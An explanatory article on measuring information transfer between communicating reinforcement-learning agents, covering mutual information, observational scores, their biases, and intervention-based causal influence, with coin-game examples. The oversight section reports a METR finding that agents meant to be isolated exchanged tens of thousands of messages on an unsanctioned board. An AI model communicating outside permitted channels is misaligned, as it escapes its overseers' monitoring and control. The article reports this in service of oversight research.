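# Measuring information transfer between communicating reinforcement-learning agents

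## Learning agents, messages and the idea of information transfer

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards behaviour that scored well. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs learn at once in a shared world, and designers often give them a way to send each other messages. After training, the programs may coordinate their actions. For example, a vehicle may drive straight to a spot that only its partner could see, or two robots may carry a load together without stumbling. Researchers have developed measures that try to quantify how much information, if any, passed from one program to another.

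Behaviour alone does not show whether agents depend on messages to coordinate. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained pairs of simulated robots in several physical settings. One robot in each pair observed a hidden variable with four possible values, and the other had to act on it. Two humanoids holding an object by fixed handles reached a success rate of 0.999 without a message channel, and adding one raised that by only 0.001. An aerial observer and a ground vehicle that never touched scored 0.000 without messages and 0.983 with a learned channel of two bits per decision. The zero baseline somewhat overstates the channel's benefit, since a hand-written controller without messages scored 0.242. Both teams look well coordinated from outside, but the humanoids did not need messages because each could feel, through the shared object, where the other was heading.

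### Agents, policies and channels

An agent is whatever chooses the actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the environment's true state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into action probabilities, and is usually a neural network or a table. A run from start to finish is called an episode. The goal of training is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, an objective that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long technical overview, defines formally.

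When there are several agents, their observations are usually private. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard cooperative case, in which all agents act simultaneously, each relying on its own history of observations and actions, and the team receives one joint reward. An agent that learns separately treats its partners as part of the environment. This causes a problem because the partners are learning too, so the environment each agent faces keeps changing.

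A message channel adds another kind of action. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) divides an agent's actions into environment actions, which directly affect the world and the rewards, and communication actions, which only appear in another agent's input. The sender emits a message and the listener receives it; one agent may be both. In the notation of *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), an agent's policy changes from π(a | τ), the probability of action a given its own history τ, to π(a | τ, m), where m stands for the incoming messages. If those probabilities are the same for every m, the agent receives messages but they don't affect how it acts.

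*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a survey of the field, describes symbols that start with no meaning and no rules of use, and acquire both through play. It also points out that the type of channel affects how the agents learn. When messages are continuous vectors, training can pass error signals back from listener to sender, and the two networks in effect become one large network. Discrete symbols block these signals, so the agents can learn only from reward.

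Agents can usually also pass information outside the explicit message channel. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel in which agents that could not send messages used pointing, guiding and pushing instead. In other experiments, agents passed information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what their messages contained. Any behavior that another agent can observe may carry information, and an analyst who logs only the official messages will miss it.

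### The coin game

In a simple example game, the sender sees the result of a fair coin flip, but the listener does not. The sender emits one of two messages, 0 or 1, and the listener receives the message and guesses how the coin landed. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

The game is a Lewis signalling game, named after the philosopher David Lewis. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) defines this as a game in which each state of the world has exactly one action that earns a reward, and the agents always receive the same reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the two-state case. Without a channel, the listener can only guess, and both agents earn 0.5 on average. If the sender uses 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and the listener answers accordingly, both earn 1.

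Learning agents can find such a code on their own. Suppose the sender keeps a table with one value for each pairing of face and message, and the listener keeps one for each pairing of message and guess, all starting at zero. On every round, each agent picks the option with the highest value, breaking ties at random and occasionally trying another option. It then moves the value it used a tenth of the way towards the reward. This is a single-step version of the independent Q-learning that Amato describes. Say the first win comes on heads, with message 0 and the guess heads. Both agents now hold a value of 0.1 for what they just did, so the sender tends to send message 0 for heads and the listener tends to guess heads when it receives message 0, which leaves message 1 free for tails.

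If the first win had come with message 1, the opposite code would probably have developed, and it would have worked just as well. Garrido-Merchán concludes that separate training runs will generally produce incompatible codes. Chauhan and Bera measured the effect of this incompatibility with their aerial observer and ground vehicle. Partners that had trained together scored 0.980, while partners from different training runs scored 0.144. In the coin game, a sender from one run and a listener from a run with the opposite code would lose every round.

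### Entropy and mutual information

The measures rest on entropy, the standard quantity for uncertainty. For a variable X whose values x occur with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result. A two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

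I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ ( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ).

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The fraction compares how often x and y occur together with how often they would if X and Y were independent. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, and swapping X and Y does not change it. It is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats, so two papers can report different numbers for the same behaviour.

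X is the coin and Y is the message. With a perfect sender, only two combinations of face and message occur, each with probability 0.5. Each face and each message also has probability 0.5, so the fraction is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 for both combinations. Its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the total is 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty about the coin.

Now let the sender emit the wrong message 10% of the time. The two correct combinations have probability 0.45 each and the two wrong ones 0.05 each, so

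I = 0.9 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits.

A listener that trusts this sender still wins 90% of rounds, so 0.531 bits does not mean "right about half the time". Even occasional errors greatly reduce the information transferred, because the listener never knows which messages are wrong.

If the sender ignores the coin and picks messages at random, all four combinations have probability 0.25, so every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0. The message therefore carries 0 bits about the coin.

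The formula does not depend on which message goes with which face. A sender that is wrong every time also scores 1 bit, since a listener could learn to reverse its messages. Mutual information measures how much information is available in a message, not whether a particular listener can use it.

Sometimes a third variable matters. Conditional mutual information is what remains between X and Y once Z is known:

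I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ ( p(x,y|z) / (p(x|z) p(y|z)) ).

Suppose both agents also see a second fair coin, the key, and the sender swaps its two messages whenever the key shows tails. Over many rounds, each message coincides with heads on the first coin half the time, so that coin and the message share 0 bits. Given the key, they share 1 bit, and a listener that takes the key into account wins every round. An analyst who failed to record the key would report that no information had been transferred. Conditioning can also remove a relationship, as it does when two agents' actions are related only because both agents react to the same thing.

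### What can be measured, and where

In such a game, an analyst can measure information between the sender's observation and its message, between the message and the listener's action, and between one agent's action and another's. The table gives these values in bits for several pairs of policies in the coin game. It also gives the information that the guess carries about the coin, which the reward depends on.

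| Sender | Listener | Coin and message | Message and guess | Coin and guess | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Follows the message | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | Follows the message | 0.531 | 1 | 0.531 | 0.9 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | Misreads 10% of messages | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.82 |
| Sends at random | Follows the message | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always right | Always guesses heads | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

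As long as the message is the listener's only source, the guess cannot carry more information about the coin than the message does, and noise in the sender or listener reduces the information that reaches the guess. The agents in the bottom two rows earn no more reward than they would without a channel. In one of those rows, the listener follows messages that are unrelated to the coin, so the message and guess still share a full bit of mutual information. Researchers call the mutual information between one agent's message or action and another agent's next action instantaneous coordination. The random sender shows that this measure can be high even when the messages carry no information about the coin.

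The link between actions matters when agents have no channel or bypass it. For example, the sender might step left or right where the listener can watch. If it steps left on heads and right on tails, and the listener learns to read the step, the step and the guess share 1 bit of information even though the sender sent no message.

### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues named the two halves of communication positive signalling and positive listening, terms now in general use. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically dependent on its observations or its actions. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than it would if it received an empty message (a vector of zeros) instead. They concede that these definitions are loose and that most agents with a channel will satisfy them to some degree, so it is more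 useful to measure how much of each an agent shows.

Signalling is a correlation that an analyst can estimate from a log of what happened. Listening is causal, because it concerns what the agent would have done if the message had been different. For example, if a sender always emits 0, the message shares no information with the listener's guess, but the listener might still have switched its guess if it had received a 1. The analyst has to change the message to find out.

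*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which one agent appears to act on another's message. In a simulated hunt on a grid, one agent found the prey and broadcast a message at step 9. A second agent, which the designers had made blind, reversed direction at step 10 and headed for the prey. This could be a coincidence, since it is a single episode, but the second agent could not have seen the prey itself.

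Communication requires the sender's signal to depend on what it observes or intends, and the listener's behaviour to change because of that signal. If only one of these conditions holds, the reward in the coin game stays at 0.5, and Garrido-Merchán explains why agents can get stuck there. No code increases the sender's reward if the listener ignores the messages, and the listener gains nothing by attending to messages that are noise. Since neither agent can improve its reward by changing alone, an ignored channel is a stable outcome of the game. A training run can therefore end at this poor solution even when the learning algorithm works correctly.

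Lowe and colleagues found that signalling can develop without a listener, even though it earns no reward. They trained pairs of agents on simple games with randomly drawn payoffs, and the messages came to predict the sender's own next action. In the great majority of test games, however, changing the message had almost no effect on what the other agent did. The apparent signals were a by-product of how the researchers had built the networks.

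### Why reward is not enough

In the coin game, reward is a good measure of communication because a listener cannot beat 0.5 without it. In most tasks, reward is harder to interpret. Lowe and colleagues still count a rise in reward after adding a channel as sufficient evidence that the agents are using it, but they warn against ranking algorithms this way, since a better score may come from better actions. Garrido-Merchán argues that a gain in reward alone does not distinguish agents that exchange information from agents that ignore the channel and coordinate by other means. Lazaridou and Baroni add that the extra network capacity that comes with a channel may help the agents learn even if no information crosses it. Garrido-Merchán's view seems right unless the comparison group has networks of the same size and receives meaningless messages. Reward can also fail to reveal communication that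 does occur. Chauhan and Bera's humanoids were already close to a perfect score, so even an accurate message that the partner acted on could have added almost nothing.

Some researchers build the measures into training. Lazaridou and Baroni describe work by Tom Eccles and colleagues, who rewarded senders when their messages had high mutual information with their own behaviour and rewarded listeners for being affected by the messages they received.

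Another motive is human oversight. Lowe and colleagues hoped that finer measures would help people monitor agents, detect faults and understand why an agent made a decision. Sometimes overseers must first discover that a channel exists. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined an incident at OpenAI, reports that roughly 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

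## Scores computed from observed messages and actions

The simplest scores can be computed from a record of the agents' messages and actions. The analyst lets the trained agents play without intervening and tabulates how often each message occurs with each action. This takes little computation and works even when the analyst cannot inspect or rerun the agents' policies. But the table shows only correlations, and the score depends on how many rounds the analyst recorded and which rounds were combined in one table.

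### From a log to a number

Lowe and colleagues set out the procedure as a short algorithm. The analyst draws up a table with one row per message and one column per action, and fills it with zeros. In each test game the agents exchange messages and act, and the analyst adds 1 to the cell for the message and action that occurred. Dividing every cell by the number of games, N, turns the counts into estimated probabilities. The row totals then give the probability of each message, and the column totals the probability of each action. Putting these estimates into the formula for mutual information gives

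I = (1/N) Σ n(m,a) log₂ ( N n(m,a) / (n(m) n(a)) ),

where n(m,a) is the count in one cell and n(m) and n(a) are its row and column totals. Empty cells add nothing.

Suppose a sender and a listener play 100 rounds of the coin game and leave this log:

| | Guesses heads | Guesses tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Message 1 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If the message and the guess were independent, the top left cell would hold about 50 × 60 / 100 = 30 rounds. It holds 40, so it contributes 0.4 × log₂(40/30) = 0.1660 bits. The other cells contribute −0.1000, −0.1170 and 0.1755 bits. The total is 0.1245 bits, or 0.0863 nats. The listener tends to guess heads after message 0 and tails after message 1, but the message removes only about an eighth of a bit of uncertainty about the guess.

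### Speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination

The table produces the speaker consistency score when it pairs each message with the sender's own next action, and the instantaneous coordination score when it pairs each message with another agent's next action. The algorithms Lowe and colleagues give for the two scores are otherwise identical.

In the basic coin game the sender only sends a message, so there is no other action for speaker consistency to measure. Suppose the sender also steps left or right after each message. If it sends 0 before every left step and 1 before every right step, and steps each way equally often, its speaker consistency is 1 bit, whatever the listener does. The score therefore measures only signalling, and it can miss some of that. A sender that always steps left scores 0 even if its messages report the coin perfectly, because its step is never uncertain.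 Lowe and colleagues treat speaker consistency as sufficient but not necessary evidence of positive signalling, since an agent may send messages about what it saw or did earlier.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used instantaneous coordination in two forms. They trained teams of five agents to gather apples in a grid world, where each agent could send one symbol per step. For an agent k, another agent j and a time step t, the two scores are

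symbol to action: I(m_t^k ; a_{t+1}^j)

action to action: I(a_t^k ; a_{t+1}^j).

The symbol-to-action score covers the official channel. The action-to-action score can also pick up signals in movement.

Jaques and colleagues also report a "speaker consistency", but theirs is a different quantity, scaled from 0 to 1. For each symbol, they compute the entropy of the actions that accompany it, divide by the largest possible entropy and subtract the result from 1. They do the same for the symbols that accompany each action, and weight the two parts equally. Every symbol counts equally, however rarely the agent uses it. A symbol that occurs once in the log is accompanied by only one action, so its entropy is zero and it gets the maximum score of 1. Mutual information weights each symbol by its frequency, so these chance pairings affect it less. Two papers can therefore report very different speaker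 consistencies for the same agents.

To summarise a team in one number, Jaques and colleagues averaged each pair's score over all time steps and then took the highest average. The maximum suited their purpose of finding out whether any pair was coordinating, but it doesn't show how many pairs were. Five agents form 20 ordered pairs, and a team in which one pair shares 1 bit and the other 19 share nothing gets the same score as a team in which every pair shares 1 bit. The highest of 20 noisy estimates will also usually lie above the true value, even if no pair coordinates.

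*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) averaged the score over pairs instead. Three simulated pursuers with no message channel chased an evader, so the score related one pursuer's movement to another's next movement. Pursuers acting at random provided a baseline. The pursuers trained with Grupen's method reached up to 0.375 bits per step, against at most 0.15 for the competing strategies. An average has the opposite weakness to a maximum because it can hide coordination within a single pair. In the five-agent team with one coordinating pair, it would be only 0.05 bits. Publishing the value for every pair would avoid both problems.

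Averaging over time also weakens the score. Jaques and colleagues found high instantaneous coordination only when they restricted the analysis to steps where one agent's influence on another was at or above its mean. Influence exceeded the mean on less than 10% of steps. Suppose a listener follows a two-valued message on one step in ten and otherwise acts at random. Its action then matches the message 55% of the time, and the two share only 0.007 bits of mutual information, even though the listener always follows the message on that one step in ten. Restricting the analysis to influential steps reveals the coordination, but part of the increase in the score probably comes from the selection, since these are the steps where the listener's behaviour shifted most.

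### Scores above zero by chance

A score of 0.007 bits is hard to interpret because independent variables can also score above zero in a finite log. Suppose the speaker picks one of two messages by flipping a fair coin, the listener ignores the message and guesses by flipping another, and the analyst records two rounds. With probability one quarter, both the message and the guess change between the rounds. Each message then occurs with a different guess, and the formula gives 1 bit. In every other case it gives 0, so the average score is 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0. Longer logs reduce the error, but positive scores that arise by chance are never offset by negative ones, because mutual information computed from counts cannot be negative.

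Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the average error. For a reasonably long log of N independent rounds, it is approximately

(messages − 1)(actions − 1) / (2N) nats.

An entropy computed from the counts in N samples is too low by about (number of values − 1)/(2N) nats. Mutual information equals the entropy of the messages plus the entropy of the actions, minus their joint entropy. The joint entropy has the largest shortfall because the joint table has the most cells, so subtracting it makes the mutual information too high.

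As a baseline, Lowe and colleagues drew messages at random, played 1,000 test games for each training run, and computed speaker consistency in nats. The true value is zero in all three settings, so the computed scores can be checked against it.

| Messages | Actions | Score predicted from bias alone | Score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.0015 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.0075 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.0315 | 0.016 |

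In the first two rows, the reported and predicted scores agree to within rounding, but in the third the reported score is about half the prediction. The agents may have rarely chosen some of the eight actions. If they regularly used only four or five, the predicted score would be between 0.0135 and 0.018. The messages do not seem to be the cause, because the reported entropy of the ten random messages was 2.298 nats, against a true value of 2.303, and the formula predicts almost exactly this shortfall. The bias is small compared with the scores of the trained agents in the same study, which ranged from 0.187 to 0.541 nats, but it would matter much more in a log of 50 games.

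The simplest remedy is to subtract the predicted bias. For the 100-round log above, the bias is 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits), so the score falls from 0.1245 to 0.117 bits. Bâ shows that in large samples this correction does not make the estimate more variable. Corrected scores can fall slightly below zero, which is necessary for estimates for independent variables to centre on zero.

Bâ also connects the bias to a significance test. If messages and actions are independent, 2N times the score in nats approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with mean (messages − 1)(actions − 1). With two messages and two actions, this value exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. For the 100-round log, it is 200 × 0.0863 = 17.3, far above that threshold. A 20-round log with the same proportions would have the same score of 0.1245 bits, but the test value would be only 3.45, which chance could reasonably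 explain.

An analyst can also estimate the bias by shuffling. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* shuffled one of two recorded variables 100 times to break the link between them, and took the average score of the shuffled data as the bias. It counted a cell's score as significant only if it exceeded the highest shuffled score. This comparison is called a surrogate test. For agents, the analyst shuffles the actions across rounds and leaves the messages in place. Each action keeps its frequency, so rarely used actions don't cause problems. An analyst who reports the maximum over 20 pairs can also take the maximum of each shuffled data set, to account for pairs that score high by chance.

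Both methods assume that rounds are independent. Successive steps in an episode are usually dependent, since an agent walking left is likely to keep walking left. A thousand steps from five episodes therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand separate games, and shuffling whole episodes is safer than shuffling single steps.

### When the right reply depends on the situation

More data will not fix an error that comes from pooling different situations. Suppose the listener in the coin game also sees a card, drawn afresh each round. If the card reads "match", the listener wins by naming the face of the coin, and if it reads "opposite", by naming the other face. The sender always reports the coin truthfully, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and the listener always replies correctly. A log of 200 rounds might look like this:

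| Card | Message | Guesses heads | Guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Match | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Opposite | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Opposite | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Both together | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Both together | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The listener wins every round and could not do so without the message. But in the pooled rows, each message occurs equally often with each guess, so instantaneous coordination is 0.

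Lowe and colleagues describe this failure in a game with payoffs drawn at random each round. One agent truthfully announces which of two actions it will take. The other can see the payoffs and chooses the best reply, which may be either of its own two actions depending on the payoffs. Over many rounds, the listener takes both actions equally often after either announcement, so the expected score is 0 even though the listener attends to every message. A low instantaneous coordination score is therefore weak evidence that an agent ignores its messages, particularly in tasks where the meaning of a message depends on the surroundings.

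Conditional mutual information, I(message; action | observation), fixes this problem and also recovers the hidden link in the coin game with a key. With a log, the analyst computes the score separately for each situation and averages the results, weighted by how often each situation occurs. In the card game this gives 1 bit. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026), a paper on fairness in automated decisions, proves that conditional mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent once the third is known.

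Conditioning on the observation can detect listening only if the message still varies when the observation is fixed. In the game with random payoffs, both agents see the payoffs. If the sender chose its action from them by a fixed rule, the payoffs would determine the message announcing that action, and the conditional score would be 0 even if the listener used the message. The log would contain no rounds with the same payoffs but different messages, so only an experiment that changes the message could show whether the listener uses it.

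Conditioning also needs more data. If the log divides evenly among K situations, each table contains N/K rounds and has K times the bias. Averaging the tables does not reduce this bias, so the total is K(messages − 1)(actions − 1)/(2N). Two cards double the bias. If an analyst distinguishes 50 situations in a log of 100 rounds, each has about two rounds, and independent messages and guesses will score roughly 0.25 bits, as in the two-round example. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* simulated related three-variable measures and found that two common corrections worked well with more than four samples for each cell of the three-way table. By that standard, the card game, which has eight cells, would need just over 32 rounds. An agent that sees a camera image has too many possible observations to count.

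With continuous payoffs, no situation repeats, so each table contains one round and the estimate is exactly 0 whatever the agents do. The analyst therefore has to group similar situations. For two-action games with random payoffs, a sensible grouping uses the listener's best reply to each announcement: always the first action, always the second, the same action as the sender, or the opposite action. If the payoffs are independent draws, each group contains a quarter of the games. A perfect listener then scores 0.5 bits when the sender picks its action at random, because the announcement changes the best reply in only half the games.

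Such a grouping requires knowledge of the game, and a poor grouping brings back the original error. Dividing observations into finer bins does not solve the problem. *MCIR* (2026), a paper on explaining models' predictions, warns that empty cells and bias can become substantial when the number of bins or conditioning variables grows with the sample. Paninski (2003) proved that misapplying the most common estimators can give arbitrarily poor results even with unlimited data.

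### Signals longer than one step

All these scores relate a message to a single later action. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cover only two consecutive time steps and miss messages that take several symbols to convey. For example, a sender might report the coin with two symbols, using 00 or 11 for heads and 01 or 10 for tails, each equally often. Either symbol alone is as likely after heads as after tails, so it shares 0 bits with the listener's guess. A score computed one symbol at a time would therefore be 0, even though the two symbols together identify the coin exactly and share 1 bit with the guess.

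A delay between message and response has a similar effect. If the listener hears the message at step 1, walks to a table and guesses at step 5, the score relates the message to the listener's first movement instead of its guess. An analyst who suspects a delay of four steps can compute I(m_t; a_{t+4}) instead, but trying many delays and reporting the highest score favours estimates that are too high by chance, just as taking the maximum over pairs does.

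Treating each string of symbols as one message solves the problem of multi-symbol codes in principle, but the table grows quickly. With ten symbols and eight actions, about 3,150 independent rounds reduce the expected bias to 0.01 nats. Three-symbol strings have 1,000 possible values, so reaching the same bias takes about 350,000 rounds. The table for transfer entropy, which also accounts for the listener's own past, grows in the same way.

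### Context independence, message entropy and prediction

Some researchers ask whether each message has a single meaning. Context independence, which Ben Bogin, Mor Geva and Jonathan Berant introduced in 2018, starts from a list of concepts, such as the colours of objects in a scene. For each concept c, the analyst finds the message m^c that most strongly indicates it, then computes

CI = (1/|C|) Σ p(m^c | c) p(c | m^c),

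where |C| is the number of concepts. The first probability is how often the sender uses that message when the concept applies, and the second is how often the concept applies when the sender uses that message. With heads and tails as the concepts, a perfect sender scores 1 and a sender that is wrong 10% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Context independence measures the link from observation to message, and penalises synonyms. If the sender reports a coin flip using two messages interchangeably for heads and two for tails, it scores only 0.5, although its messages carry 1 bit about the coin. The score for meaningless messages also depends on the size of the vocabulary. Lowe and colleagues report baseline scores for random messages of 0.137 with four messages and two actions, and 0.021 with ten messages and eight actions. Comparing the context independence of agents with different vocabularies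 can therefore be misleading.

An even simpler score is message entropy, the uncertainty about which message the sender will emit for a given input. A sender that emits 0 in every round has zero entropy and conveys nothing, even though researchers often read low entropy as a sign that the sender consistently uses one message for a given input. Lowe and colleagues conclude that entropy measures neither signalling nor listening. It becomes informative when the analyst also computes the entropy of messages across all inputs. Subtracting the average entropy for a given input from this overall entropy gives the mutual information between input and message. The overall entropy is also the upper limit on how much information a message can share with any other variable.

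When messages are too long or varied to count, an analyst can train a classifier to predict actions from them. Li, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using four simulated predators that hunted prey but could not see one another. One classifier predicted each predator's action from the message it sent, and the researchers used its accuracy as a measure of positive signalling. Another predicted the action from the combined messages the predator received, excluding its own contribution, and they called its accuracy positive listening. In general, the second classifier's accuracy rose with message size.

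Accuracy on received messages measures the same link as instantaneous coordination and is also a correlation, so the classifier may succeed because sender and listener are reacting to the same prey. Accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. If a listener guesses heads 90% of the time, a classifier that always predicts heads is 90% accurate without using the message.

Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that turns predictions into information. If a classifier assigns probability q(a | m) to action a after message m, then

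I(A;M) ≥ H(A) + average of log q(a | m).

Suppose a listener guesses heads and tails equally often, so that H(A) is 1 bit. A classifier gives 90% probability to the guess it considers more likely and is right 90% of the time. The average logarithm is −0.469, so the message and guess share at least 0.531 bits. An overconfident classifier that gives 99% probability but is right equally often yields a lower bound of only 0.323 bits. A low result may therefore reflect a poor classifier. Testing the classifier on the rounds it trained on can make the result too high, because it may have memorised them. Zhu and colleagues predict the senders' own actions, so their version measures signalling, and they use it to train the agents rather than to evaluate them.

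Classifiers can also condition on rich observations. The analyst compares a classifier trained on the observation alone with one trained on both the observation and the message. Lowe and colleagues did this for their games with random payoffs, predicting the sender's action from the listener's input. Removing the message did not significantly reduce accuracy, because the sender's likely action was already predictable from the payoffs. The messages therefore gave the listener almost no additional information about that action.

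## Testing whether a message changes what the listener does

A log contains only the messages the sender sent, but an analyst who can run the listener's policy can also test other messages. The analyst takes one moment from a game, replaces the message, keeps everything else the listener sees and remembers the same, and compares the listener's action probabilities under the two messages. Any difference is an effect of the message, because nothing else changed. Deliberately changing one variable like this is called an intervention.

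In the coin game, suppose the listener guesses heads with probability 0.9 after receiving message 0. The analyst reruns the same policy with message 1, and the probability falls to 0.1. The test also works in the game with the card, where the pooled score is 0, because swapping the message reverses the guess with either card.

### What to hold fixed

If the listener has a memory, the analyst must hold both the memory and the observation fixed. Suppose the sender reports a coin flip at step 1 and repeats the report at step 2, and the listener acts only on the first report. The second message still predicts the listener's guess perfectly. An analyst who compares rounds where that message was 0 with rounds where it was 1 will wrongly conclude that it affects the guess, because the listener's memory also differs between those rounds. If the analyst instead restores the memory the listener had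 just before step 2 and changes only the second message, the guess stays the same.

Statisticians call such a hidden route a back-door path, in which a common cause makes two variables move together although neither affects the other. Lowe and colleagues warn that the analyst must condition on every variable that can affect the listener's action. This was easy in their main experiments because agents carried nothing over from one round to the next. Jaques and colleagues trained agents with recurrent networks, which keep an internal state from step to step, so they conditioned on that state as well as on the observation. They could store every input because they had built the agents, but an outside auditor may have no access to the internal state.

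Swapping one message at a time can also miss an effect. Suppose the sender reports the coin three times and the listener follows the majority. Changing any single report leaves two correct ones, so the guess does not change, even though the three reports together determine it. Changing all three at once would reveal the effect.

### The causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues turned the swap into a score, the causal influence of communication. In each test game, the analyst reads off the sender's probability p(m) of sending each possible message, feeds every message in turn to the listener, and records the resulting action probabilities p(a|m). The listener's average policy is p(a) = Σ p(m) p(a|m). The score for that game is

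Σ p(m) p(a|m) log ( p(a|m) / p(a) ),

summed over all messages and actions, and the final score is the average over games.

This measure is also mutual information, but the analyst computes it within each game and then averages across games. For instantaneous coordination, the analyst pools the games first, which is why that measure fails in the card game. Reading probabilities directly from the policy also avoids the upward bias that short logs introduce, so a listener that ignores its messages scores exactly 0, however few games the analyst tests.

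The weights p(m) can make the score 0 even when the listener follows every message. In the coin game, a perfect sender always sends 0 when the coin shows heads. Only one message then has any weight, so p(a) equals p(a|m), the logarithm is 0, and the score is 0 in every round. One remedy is to weight the messages by how often they occur given what the listener can see. The listener cannot see the coin, so each message gets a weight of one half and the score is 1 bit. Lowe and colleagues largely avoided this problem because both agents saw the same payoffs and the senders still chose their messages partly at random.

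### The influence reward

Jaques and colleagues developed a closely related quantity at about the same time, as a reward for the sender. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log ( P(a) / Q(a) ).

The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same. Let z stand for everything the analyst holds fixed. The influence of message m on one listener is

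D( p(a|m,z) ‖ p(a|z) ), where p(a|z) = Σ p(m′|z) p(a|m′,z).

The sender's reward is the sum, over all the other agents, of the divergence between two policies. The first is the listener's policy given the actual message, and the second is its policy averaged over all the messages m′ it might have received instead.

Suppose a sender sends message 0 in 90% of rounds and message 1 in the rest, and the listener always guesses heads after message 0 and tails after message 1. Overall, the listener guesses heads 90% of the time. Message 0 raises the probability of heads from 90% to 100%, an influence of log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits. Message 1 raises the probability of tails from 10% to 100%, an influence of log₂(1/0.1) = 3.322 bits. The average influence over rounds is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, which equals the mutual information between message and guess.

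This holds in general. The expected influence is

Σ p(m|z) Σ p(a|m,z) log ( p(a|m,z) / p(a|z) ).

Since p(m|z) p(a|m,z) equals the joint probability p(a,m|z), multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p(m|z) turns it into p(a,m|z) / ( p(a|z) p(m|z) ). The result is the formula for the conditional mutual information, I(message; action | z). Jaques and colleagues nevertheless rewarded the divergence for each individual message, because they expected a sender to learn more easily if it could tell which of its messages had an effect.

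The sender needs the listener's policy to compute the reward. In a later experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a second network that learned to predict the other agents' actions, and the agent used these predictions to estimate its own influence. Errors in the predictions made the estimates noisy, so agents received the reward only for influencing agents they could see.

### Messages that predicted actions and changed nothing

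In 2019, Lowe and colleagues used interventions to show that an observational score can be badly misleading. Two agents played games in which each had two, four or eight actions, with four, six or ten messages respectively. Before every round, the program drew each entry of both agents' payoff tables from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. The researchers used random payoffs because agents playing the same table every round had not learned to communicate. Each agent had its own payoffs, so their interests overlapped only partly. Both agents saw both tables. One agent, chosen at random, sent a message, the other replied, and then they acted simultaneously.

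Each agent had a two-layer network with separate output layers for the action, the message and an estimate of the expected reward. The agents learned by REINFORCE, a basic method that makes a choice more likely when it brings more reward than expected. Training lasted 250,000 games, and the researchers repeated it with ten random seeds. The table gives the speaker consistency in nats.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
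|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Listeners receive random messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The scrambled condition, in the second row, is the most informative. Throughout training, the program replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it, so what a sender sent could not affect the other agent. The senders' messages still predicted their own actions just as well as in the condition with real messages. The agents also earned nearly the same amount per game: 1.43, 1.63 and 1.12 with real messages, and 1.42, 1.60 and 1.13 with scrambled ones.

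The cause was the layers that the action and message outputs shared. For the agent to choose good actions, the last shared layer must represent games so that a linear boundary separates those that call for one action from those that call for another. The message output also divides this layer with linear boundaries, so even with random, untrained weights it tends to send different messages on different sides of the action boundary. A plot of the layer's activity showed games clustered by action, but there were no such clusters in a network that produced only messages.

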